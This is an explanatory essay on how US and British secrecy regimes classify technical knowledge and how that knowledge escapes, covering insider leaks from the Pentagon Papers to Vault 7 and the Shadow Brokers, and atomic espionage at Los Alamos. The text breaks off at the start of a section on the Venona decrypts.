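# Leaks of secret technical knowledge and whether secrecy can contain it

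## How government secrecy works and what it tries to protect

Governments keep some technical knowledge secret because a rival who had it could build a weapon, defeat a defence or read protected messages. They do so through a secrecy regime, which is the set of laws, markings, vetting and habits an institution uses to limit who may know something. Much of what these regimes cover gets out anyway. Insiders pass it to newspapers or foreign states, and occasionally someone releases a document by mistake. Any unauthorized passing of protected information, deliberate or accidental, is a leak. Independent discovery, in which an outsider reaches the same knowledge without access to the secret, is not.

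The American secrecy system is the best documented. Presidents have run most of it by executive order since March 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt issued the first one under a 1938 statute about military installations. According to *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, a Congressional Research Service study, Congress gave no sign when it passed that statute that it expected a classification system to follow. The present rules come from Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate statute that works quite differently.

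### From a measurement to a marked document

Suppose an engineer at a Navy laboratory measures how much noise a new submarine makes at a given speed. The number would help a rival's sonar designers, but it is not legally secret until someone with the right authority decides that it is.

The official who first decides to classify information is called an original classification authority. This can be the president, the vice president, an agency head or other official designated by the president, or someone to whom one of these has delegated the power in writing. Under Obama's executive order, the official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national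 security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt should leave the information unclassified. The order prohibits classifying information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition.

If the engineer has no authority to classify the number (most engineers don't), she protects it as if it were classified and sends it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An official can also classify a collection of facts that are each harmless alone if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification.

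The official then picks a level. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The order attaches no numbers to these phrases, so two careful officials could well disagree. An official who is unsure chooses the lower level. If the official classifies the noise figure as Secret, the document is marked with that level, the classifier's identity, a reason and a date or event at which the secrecy ends. Each portion of the text also has its own marking.

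A month later, a colleague writes a briefing that quotes the figure. She does not need classification authority to mark it. She copies the marking from the source, adds her name, lists her sources and, if their declassification dates differ, uses the latest. This is derivative classification, and it happens every time somebody summarizes or extracts from secret material, whereas the original decision happens once. To keep it consistent, agencies write security classification guides, which set out what is secret in a given subject, at which level, why and for how long.

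The guides are often poor. The Information Security Oversight Office, which audits the system, reviewed nine of them line by line in fiscal 2024, from the Departments of Commerce and State and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), eight had some deficiency. Two failed to give a level for each element of information, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. Nine guides are a small sample, but derivative classifiers, who do the everyday marking, have to guess when a guide is vague.

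### Who may read it

To open the briefing, a reader needs a clearance at its level. A clearance is official permission to see classified information, granted after vetting. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95 percent of the investigations. Investigators used to reinvestigate each clearance holder every few years. Continuous automated record checks have replaced those reinvestigations, which the agency ended, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting.

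It is hard to say how many people hold a security clearance. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the latest official figure for the whole government, about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022. That figure counts everyone eligible to see classified information or to hold a sensitive position, and many of them never open a secret file.

Many people who are eligible for access to classified information do not have it. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, counted 4,243,937 people eligible on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, about 1.25 million of them at Top Secret. Newer data cover only the War Department (formerly the Defense Department), without four of its intelligence agencies. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted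 Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* show the department's eligible population rising through the third quarter of fiscal 2026, though the council notes that the total includes people who have left but remain in the system. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for cleared workers, reads the same series as showing roughly 5.5 million people eligible in early fiscal 2026 and 2.2 to 2.4 million with access. The number of people who can read secrets is therefore probably closer to three million than to 5.5 million.

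None of these figures can be trusted much beyond the first digit. GAO checked 305 vetting statistics from seven agencies and judged 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that there was no comprehensive count of people with clearances before 2010, and that an official estimate of 2.4 million from 2009 was far too low.

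A security clearance alone doesn't give someone access to a secret. They must also have a need to know, which means that their work requires that particular information. Compartmentalization goes further by splitting a secret so that each person sees only the part they need. For example, an engineer who measures a propeller's noise may never see the drawings of it. General Leslie Groves imposed strict compartmentalization on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

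One reason to limit how many people know a secret is that each additional person raises the chance of a leak. If each of *n* people has the same small, independent chance *p* of passing the secret to an adversary in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *np* while *np* is small. With an illustrative *p* of one in ten thousand, the risk is about 1 percent a year for a hundred people and about 9.5 percent for a thousand.

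*Security Classification of Information*, a manual for classifiers that FAS hosts online, contains a fuller model of the same kind. In this model, risk rises in proportion to the number of people who know the secret. It also depends on how many messages they send, how many copies they make, how many unauthorized people receive one and how likely those recipients are to pass it on. The risk that an outsider overhears careless talk seems to grow with the *square* of the number who know, because it depends on conversations between colleagues. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950. When the formula was worked through with estimated values, conversations between project workers in nonsecure places came out as a major source of disclosures. That result is not based on a count of actual leaks, though the manual cites similar observations from industrial espionage.

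### When the secrecy ends

Under Obama's order, every original classification decision must have an end point. If the Navy official can't name an earlier date or event, the noise figure stays secret for ten years, or for up to 25 if its sensitivity requires it. A measurement from 2026 would then stay secret until 2036, or 2051 at the latest.

Records of permanent historical value then lose their classification automatically at the end of their 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. An agency head can exempt specific information on nine grounds. One is that its release would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Another is that release would harm the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon system, which might well keep the submarine's number secret for decades more. Most exempted records open at 50 years. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction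 and the identities of human intelligence sources can stay closed until 75 years, and longer if an interagency appeals panel agrees, even though the order forbids indefinite classification.

### Restricted Data

Ordinary information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but nuclear weapons information is secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers data on making and using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists until the government removes it from the category.

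Restricted Data also doesn't have to belong to the government, whereas the Navy's noise figure could become secret only because the government owned it. On the government's reading, a private physicist who works out a weapon design at home from published sources has produced Restricted Data. The government acted on that reading in 1979, when it went to federal court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's drawings of the inside of a hydrogen bomb. Morland was a journalist without a security clearance, and according to Wilson he had worked from interviews with weapons scientists and from encyclopedia articles. The government eventually dropped the case, so no higher court settled whether the state can forbid citizens to publish their own deductions.

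Restricted Data also has no end date. The Atomic Energy Commission, which first ran the system, held that no practical time limit was possible, and according to FAS's manual, such data can "live forever".

In early 1946, while a congressional committee was working on the new atomic law, Groves chose to leak news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson writes that the Restricted Data category might never have existed without that leak.

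### Universities, exports and the British system

American university research sits mostly outside both systems. Obama's order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", but the policy behind this rule predates the order. In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring technology from open American laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported in 1982 that universities accounted for little of the loss and that openness helped American research stay ahead. The panel also accepted that the government might impose restrictions lighter than classification in a narrow grey area.

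Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible. This meant basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Where national security required control of such research and it was federally funded, the government was to classify it rather than restrict it in some lesser way.

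Export law can restrict technical information even when it is unclassified. The State Department's arms rules and the Commerce Department's rules on goods with both civil and military uses cover technical data as well as hardware. Emailing a controlled drawing abroad, or explaining it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory, can require a licence. Both sets of rules exempt fundamental research, but a university can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor block publication.

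Britain also has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, but the lowest covers nearly all routine government work. The two countries differ more in their criminal law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a serving or former intelligence officer commits a crime by disclosing anything about the work without authority, whether or not it does harm. For most other officials, the disclosure has to be damaging. The United States has no single equivalent, and its prosecutors rely mainly on the Espionage Act of 1917 and some narrower statutes.

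### Four things a regime may protect

"The secret" of a weapon or a machine can mean several things, and they escape in different ways.

One thing government secrecy tries to protect is the fact that something is possible. A rival who learns that a method works no longer risks spending years on a dead end. A single sentence or a visible test can reveal that it works, and the disclosure can't be undone.

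Most people picture secret technical knowledge as a written design, such as drawings, formulas, specifications or code. Markings and safes suit written designs well because people can count documents and lock them up. But documents are also easy to copy, and Morland's drawings suggest that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct a design's central idea without seeing the documents.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A government cannot put a classification stamp on it, and it spreads mostly when the people who have it move.

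The last group is physical objects and files, such as enriched uranium, a cipher machine, or the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that training produces and which let anyone with suitable computers run the model. Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought protection should focus on this group. Wilson notes that J. Robert Oppenheimer argued after the war for putting control of nuclear materials ahead of control of documents. A state that knows the physics still can't make a bomb without the material. Files fit this group less well than uranium does, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

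### Three aims

Whether a secrecy regime has worked depends on its goal. One possible goal is permanent denial, which means that no unauthorized person ever gets the knowledge. According to FAS's manual, the only ways to keep something absolutely secret are to tell nobody or to use "the Captain Kidd method", named after the pirate who in legend killed the men who had buried his treasure. Neither is practical for most government secrets, because governments need more than one living person to know them.

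The manual says classification can achieve its second aim, delay. This is measured by lead time, the interval between the first holder having a capability and a rival having it. Information takes time to travel even without secrecy, and classification extends the interval until the rival makes the discovery independently, a spy or leaker delivers it, someone reveals it by accident, or the government releases it. Even a government with perfect security and no early release therefore gains only as much time as the rival's own research takes. A weapon's lead time may end sooner, because deployment lets an adversary observe the weapon in use. Foreign sonar crews, for example, can start measuring a submarine's noise once it is at sea.

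The third aim is to keep information from particular governments or groups. Export licences and clearances are meant to do this while letting the information circulate among allies, contractors and millions of vetted employees.

The American rules mix all three aims. The ordinary system, with its end dates, is built for delay, while Restricted Data comes close to an attempt at permanent denial. Whether secrecy has failed depends on the aim. If a spy gives a weapon design to one rival government after five years, permanent denial has failed, but delay has succeeded if the five years were worth having, and the design is still out of reach of every other state and of private groups. This helps explain a rule in Obama's order that can look absurd, that an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify the information. The rule protects little beyond official confirmation that a document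 is genuine when the document is on the front page of a newspaper, but if only one foreign intelligence service has a copy, most of the people the government wanted to keep it from still don't have it.

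## Insiders who disclose secrets to the public

An employee with a clearance who has a reason to make a secret public also needs access to it, a way to copy it and someone to publish it. After the disclosure, investigators try to identify the source, and a court may sentence that person. Most well-documented cases are American, partly because US prosecutors usually set out their allegations in public court papers.

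### How an employee becomes a source

Junior staff can often read a great deal of classified material. According to KEDT's *Once Reserved For Spies, Espionage Act Now Used Against Suspected Leakers* (2017), a public radio report, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Reality Winner were all young, junior figures with access to highly classified material. Manning was an Army private. Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Winner was a 25-year-old contractor who leaked an NSA document about Russian meddling in the 2016 election. Agencies need people to run servers and search databases, and the need-to-know rule depends largely on those people obeying it. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to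 journalist* (2026), the authorities allege that he opened five classified reports that fell outside his work.

Motives vary. Snowden objected to mass surveillance. Prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones in January 2026 with sending secrets to a Washington Post reporter. He told investigators he was angry about "recent government activity", according to *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026). The FBI says Brinksman was romantically involved with the journalist he allegedly helped. None of them seems to have done it for money, so a check on their finances would probably not have singled them out.

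The outlet affects how much the public sees. A newspaper usually publishes only what it considers newsworthy and may hold back names or technical details. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, has released large collections with much less selection. American law treats both far more leniently than the source. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, calls this the "source/distributor divide", in which the government can prosecute an employee who leaks but has very little power to stop or punish journalists who publish the leaked material.

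Investigators now do much of their work with computer records. In Brinksman's case they matched five articles to five classified reports and looked up who had opened each report. Even if a thousand people had opened one of the reports, few of them would also have opened the other four, so comparing all five narrows the search. They also found that no more than six people had visited the journalist's web page from the government facility between March and October 2026. They say Brinksman was the only person they could identify who had opened all five reports and viewed all five articles. These records show that he had the opportunity, but they don't by themselves prove that he passed anything on. The investigators also cite his emails and phone records.

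Prison sentences vary widely. Winner received 63 months, while a military court sentenced Manning to 35 years, which President Obama commuted to about seven. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, nearly all prosecutions of journalists' sources end in a plea. A defendant who goes to trial gains little by arguing that the public needed to know, because that is not technically relevant under the law.

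### Four large disclosures

The Pentagon Papers were a secret Defense Department history of American decisions about Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the research organization RAND, had worked on the study and had access to a copy. The table compares his case with three later ones. Its third column covers the period from roughly when the copying began until the authorities or the public knew the person's name.

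| Source | Material taken | Time until identified | Motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, 1971 | About 7,000 pages | About 20 months | To help end the Vietnam War | Judge dismissed the charges in 1973 |
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | More than 600,000 documents | About five months | To start a debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | 35 years, commuted to about seven |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Disputed, up to 1.5 million documents on official estimates | About a year | To expose mass surveillance | Charged, but living in Russia |
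| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Hundreds of documents | More than a year | To inform and impress online friends | 15 years |

These counts are not equally reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* gives the Manning figure, which covers what WikiLeaks published from the Defense Department. The Snowden figure is an official estimate of what he removed, and the journalists he dealt with received far less.

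Ellsberg spent many nights at a photocopier, while Manning copied hundreds of thousands of files onto discs small enough to carry out of her office in Iraq. Digital storage meant that the labour of copying no longer limited how much a source could leak. It also let sources leak more than they could read. Ellsberg had read much of the history he released, but nobody could have read 600,000 documents and judged what each might do before releasing them.

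Storage has also made leakers easier to trace. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents people accused of leaking, told KEDT that in the mid-1990s the government never caught them, because it lacked evidence. Winner was arrested two days after the FBI learned of her leak. Investigators knew that someone had printed the document at her office, and she had reportedly been in email contact with the outlet that published it.

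Even so, automated monitoring did not stop any of the four people in the table before their material leaked. Ellsberg's name came out within days of the first newspaper story. An online acquaintance reported Manning, and Snowden identified himself. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets to a group on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop, but he kept his access until the documents had spread across the internet and reporters were tracing them.

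### Vault 7

The files that Ellsberg and Manning released mostly described what the government had done or thought, but in 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, took the agency's hacking tools.

Schulte worked in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign computer networks. The fullest official account of his case is the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. In March 2016 managers moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to give himself control of a project he no longer worked on. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered that developers lose those rights. But he had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his access, copy the backups of the whole archive of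 hacking tools and delete hundreds of log files. He then sent the archive to WikiLeaks.

The CIA had noticed the small breach of the rules but did not learn of the theft until March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish the files under the name "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It equated the lower figure to 11.6 million pages, more than 1,600 times the length of the Pentagon Papers. The range is so wide because the network kept too few records for investigators to determine what had been taken.

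The network lacked other basic protections. Staff shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable storage, and most of the sensitive tools were not compartmentalized. Users could access old data indefinitely. The network had nevertheless passed certification and met every agency requirement at the time. The task force added that if a foreign state had received the files and kept them secret, the CIA might still not have known about the loss.

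WikiLeaks published only part of what Schulte took. By October 2017 it had released user guides and a limited amount of source code. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to move. Prosecutors still said the disclosures had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and immediately damaged its ability to collect foreign intelligence. The center had made matters worse by not preparing for its tools to become public.

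After three trials, a judge sentenced Schulte in 2024 to 40 years in prison, including a little over six for child sexual abuse images found on his computer. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls it the longest sentence for disclosing defence information outside traditional spying for a state. Prosecutors had argued that he acted from spite and belonged with those who spied for the Soviet Union and Russia, such as Aldrich Ames, rather than with people who give a newspaper a few documents out of a "misguided sense of the public interest".

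### The Shadow Brokers

A second set of American hacking tools appeared before Schulte's files were published. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced online that it had tools from the "Equation Group", a security company's name for a team that researchers widely identify with the NSA. It posted some of them as proof and offered to auction the rest. The auction attracted little money, and the group gave more away over the following months. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that let attackers run their own programs on other people's Microsoft Windows machines. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

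Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers. It locked each victim's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and operations. It spread until a researcher found a web address that worked as an off switch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

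NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread using stolen passwords and two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military, and a White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The NSA's exploits can't account for all of that damage, because the stolen passwords also helped NotPetya spread through networks with up-to-date software.

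The Shadow Brokers released working code for EternalBlue, so attackers were using it within weeks. A rival who had only read a leaked memo about EternalBlue would have learned that a flaw existed, but would still have had to find it and write the code.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. An insider may have supplied them. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, in August 2016 and found that he had taken home an enormous quantity of secret material over two decades. He received a nine-year prison sentence for keeping it, but prosecutors never charged him with giving it to anyone. Alternatively, an NSA operator may have left the tools on a computer outside the agency, where somebody found them. Many American officials and outside experts suspected Russian intelligence but published no proof. The case may therefore not be an insider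 disclosure.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, was using versions of some of the NSA's tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. If so, the NSA's use of the tools had revealed some of them to at least one rival before the leak.

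### What agencies tightened, and what happened next

The uproar over the Pentagon Papers was largely about how much the government classified. Time reported in 1971 that officials' freedom to classify documents was likely to be "sharply curtailed", and in 1972 President Nixon reduced the number of people who could classify them. This change did little to stop anyone with access from copying a file. By the time Manning reached Iraq, documents that would once have been kept in separate safes were on shared networks.

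After Manning's leaks, the Pentagon restricted removable drives on its classified computers, and Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats. The press freedom group CPJ described a scheme that required federal employees to watch their colleagues' behaviour for signs of unauthorized disclosure. Snowden got past these measures in 2012 and 2013. As a system administrator he had legitimate reasons to move files, and the NSA had reportedly not yet installed its newest monitoring software at his site in Hawaii.

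The NSA then began requiring two people for some administrator tasks. The CIA monitored its main office network but had not extended that monitoring to the separate systems that teams such as Schulte's used. The CIA task force admitted that the agency had moved "too slowly" after breaches elsewhere in government. It recommended compartmentalizing hacking tools and strictly enforcing need-to-know. In Teixeira's case, the main failure was that supervisors who saw him breaking the rules did not take away his access. The Air Force disciplined 15 people over it, and the Pentagon ordered units to tighten their control of top-secret material.

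Agencies repeatedly closed one route on one system, and the next leaker used another. The 2026 cases suggest that the newer controls do more to shorten leaks than to prevent them. Prosecutors say Perez-Lugones began sending photographs of documents over an encrypted messaging app in late October 2025, and the FBI had him in custody by mid-January 2026. Blocking removable drives does not stop someone from photographing documents. These cases are a biased sample, though, because they exclude leakers who have not been caught.

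### Why few leakers face charges

Agencies may have little wish to catch some of the most frequent leakers. In 1956, after a run of press leaks, the Secretary of Defense asked a committee under Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, to find the causes. Its other members were four retired admirals and generals. The Committee on Classified Information (1956) interviewed about fifty people and was mainly concerned about deliberate leaking, which it thought was increasing. It concluded that carelessness with safes and documents was "reasonably under control", and it was not much worried about talk at parties.

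The committee could rarely identify the sources of leaks, because so many people had access to each document. But it had a "strong impression" that they included civilians and officers of considerable rank who were trying to help their own branch of the military. The Army, Navy and Air Force were competing over new weapons and the money for them, and only a war could prove which was right. When one service gained by taking its case to the press, the others felt pressure to do the same. Overclassification added to the problem by reducing respect for the rules. The committee also wrote that punishment had often been too lenient and too slow.

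This impression came from interviews rather than a count, but it fits the argument Pozen made 57 years later. Pozen argues that prosecutions are rare partly because senior officials benefit from a leaky government. The usual explanation, that leakers are hard to find and a trial might reveal more secrets, is in his view true but incomplete. Officials sometimes plant secret information in the press to win support for a policy or send a message abroad, as General Groves did with the Canadian spy ring in 1946. Reporters and readers would discount anonymous stories if they were all plants. Some genuine leaks keep plants credible by making the origin of any given story uncertain. Pozen calls the many disclosures that fall between full authorization and none "pleaks". Tolerating them also quiets critics of secrecy in Congress and the press, and officials can restrain leakers informally without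 going to court.

In a reply published the same year, Sagar (2013) defended the usual explanation. He argued that legal, technological and political constraints had left the executive unable and unwilling to stop the leaks.

The number of prosecutions gives a partial test. Pozen counted roughly a dozen in the 96 years after the Espionage Act became law in 1917, eight of them under Obama. The Intercept (2021) put the total before Obama at around three, and counted eight prosecutions for leaks to the press in the four years of Donald Trump's first administration. In April 2026, the law professor Heidi Kitrosser said in Law Dork's *The dangers of the Trump admin targeting journalists' sources, with Heidi Kitrosser* that a new case against an Army veteran was the second or third of Trump's second term. Two more followed in October, against Brinksman and the former FBI director James Comey, bringing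 the total to four or five in 21 months. The rate has risen from about one case every thirty years before Obama to more than two a year in Trump's second term.

That rise in charges counts against the strongest reading of Pozen's argument, that officials tolerated leaks mainly by choice. If they did, better evidence should not have changed much, yet charges multiplied as emails, phone records and access logs began to identify sources. The Federation of American Scientists gives this better evidence as one of two explanations for the increase under Obama. The other is that WikiLeaks' disclosures provoked a harder line, which would be a change in what officials wanted. The number of charges is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

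The courts also constrain the government's efforts to stop leaks. By July 2026, Trump's second administration had issued 15 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets, nearly all in leak investigations, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026). It withdrew 11 of them under pressure from judges. Issuing so many orders suggests that the administration was unwilling to tolerate leaks.

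Pozen's account is more accurate about who gets punished. George Tenet told Congress in 1997 that the CIA reported leaks to the attorney general every week, so even two or three prosecutions a year would cover a small fraction of them. Most defendants have been contractors, analysts or soldiers rather than the senior people Coolidge's committee suspected. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave notebooks full of secrets to his biographer, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015 and received probation. Comey is the obvious exception. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026), he is charged over a single alleged disclosure to the New York Times ten years earlier, and his lawyers say he is innocent. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Espionage Act* treats the case as an example of prosecuting political enemies.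 If that is correct, the case is weak evidence that officials have stopped tolerating ordinary leaks by senior people.

### Damage and wrongdoing

Officials almost always say that a large leak has done grave harm, and outsiders can seldom check, because the evidence is usually secret too. Some of these claims have looked weaker with time. Erwin Griswold represented the government before the Supreme Court when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and the court ruled for the newspapers. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. LLRX, a legal research site, quotes his view that there was "massive overclassification" and that classifiers' main concern was not national security. When WikiLeaks published the diplomatic cables that Manning had leaked, Defense Secretary Robert Gates called the likely consequences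 for foreign policy "fairly modest".

The case that leaks cause harm is much stronger when the leaked material is a working tool. Hospitals and shipping companies could measure the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya. The damage from Vault 7 is harder to verify because the estimate comes from the agency that lost the files and the prosecutors who wanted a long sentence. Still, a hacking tool loses much of its value once its targets can study it.

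Defenders of leakers point to the government conduct that the leaks exposed. The Pentagon Papers showed that successive administrations had misled the public about Vietnam. Snowden's first published document showed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized that programme, and Congress ended it the same year. Without the leak, the public probably would not have learned of the programme, because the court that approved it met in secret. This defence covers only part of what Snowden took. He also took material on spying against foreign governments, which few people would call unlawful under American law. Neither Schulte's archive nor the Shadow Brokers' releases led to a comparable ruling.

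## Spies and the transfer of secrets to rival states

A state that gets secrets from a spy, unlike a newspaper, has good reason to keep quiet about them, so the government that lost them may believe for years that they are safe. In the Manhattan Project's internal history, officials wrote in 1944 that they believed prompt investigation had kept foreign agents from getting any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reported on the page containing this statement when the government released it. But by the end of 1944, at least three people at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, were working for Soviet intelligence or had agreed to.

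### How Groves divided the work

General Groves's compartmentalization left most workers knowing very little. Roughly 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian atomic projects, and many never knew their work had to do with a bomb. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information.

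At Los Alamos, the colour of a badge showed what its wearer could learn. Guards wore yellow and could enter the technical areas, but nobody was supposed to tell them anything classified. Clerks wore blue and could see names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries wore red and might know a great deal about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. White badges gave the widest access, though still on a need-to-know basis. According to a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy in Inference (2021), J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge.

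The colloquium relaxed the compartmentalization, and Groves tolerated this because he wanted the bomb quickly. A physicist working on one part of an unsolved problem often needed to know what another group had tried, whereas an operator at a uranium plant could do her job by watching a dial. As a result, Groves had restricted information least among the few hundred people who had the most to betray.

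Groves also had reasons for secrecy that had little to do with the Soviet Union. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on Wellerstein's account, he feared that Congress would hear of the project's enormous budget and cut off its funding, or put its leaders through hostile investigations after the war. He also wanted to keep out German and Japanese spies and, less urgently, Soviet ones. Wellerstein judges that the project stayed mostly hidden from the Axis powers and American politicians, but not from its Soviet ally.

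### What reached the press

FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) gives the project's own figures. The project's agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the 1,500 seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, agents investigated several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the "devastating energy" in tiny amounts of uranium-235. They traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless.

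The worst newspaper leak was "Forbidden City", an article by John Raper that the Cleveland Press ran on 13 March 1944. Raper, a reporter for the paper, had come across Los Alamos while on holiday in New Mexico. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog reprints the article, whose headline described a "mystery town" directed by a "2nd Einstein". Isegoria's blog post *Piecing together of bits of published information* appears to reprint Groves's own account of how he handled the press. Groves thought a radio programme about the possibility of an atomic explosion had been potentially more damaging than the article, but he added that none of these leaks had attracted any particular interest, as far as his people could find out.

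He did not try to silence the press completely. Papers near the two big production sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, could print social notes about employees, because a total blackout would have made local people curious. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, it was an "open secret" among politicians and journalists in Washington, D.C., before August 1945 that the Army was working on some kind of atomic weapon. These leaks revealed that a project existed and roughly where it was, but not how to build a bomb. Soviet intelligence had much better sources for that.

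### Three spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs had the widest access. He was a theoretical physicist and a communist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, where he joined the British bomb project and volunteered his help to the Soviet Union. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. He was one of three Britons who could see every part of that work. That August he moved to Los Alamos, where he stayed until June 1946. There he helped develop the first bombs, knew of plans for better ones, and heard early ideas about a hydrogen bomb.

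Fuchs passed on all of this, much of it as written figures. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, in September 1945 he also told his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, the other bomb fuel. Soviet planners could use these production figures to estimate how many bombs the Americans could make, which they could not have done from a bomb design alone.

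Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist on the project. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. He gave the Soviet Union information on separating uranium and an account of the plutonium bomb independent of the one Fuchs supplied.

David Greenglass was an Army sergeant and machinist who worked on moulds for the bomb's conventional explosives. He had no scientific training, and he did not know what he was building until his wife told him. She had heard it from people working for Soviet intelligence, who wanted to recruit him. He handed over sketches, a diagram of the bomb with a written explanation, and lists of colleagues, including some he thought might also spy. His testimony at a later trial suggests that he learned far more than his job required. But he couldn't supply a formula that a Soviet official asked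 him for, and when Gold later offered to visit him again, Gold's superior said it was not worth the trouble. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him the least useful of the four spies it knew about.

Other spies included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada who handed over small samples of uranium. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a total of about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project reached the Soviet Union. That is enough to describe the detailed engineering of machines and factories as well as the central ideas.

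### The Venona decrypts

Investigators found Fuchs because of a Soviet mistake. Soviet intelligence officers in New York sent their reports to Moscow in a cipher that nobody can break if each page of its key is used only once, but Soviet suppliers had issued some pages twice. American codebreakers began working on the stored messages in 1943, in a programme later called Venona, and slowly recovered parts of the text.

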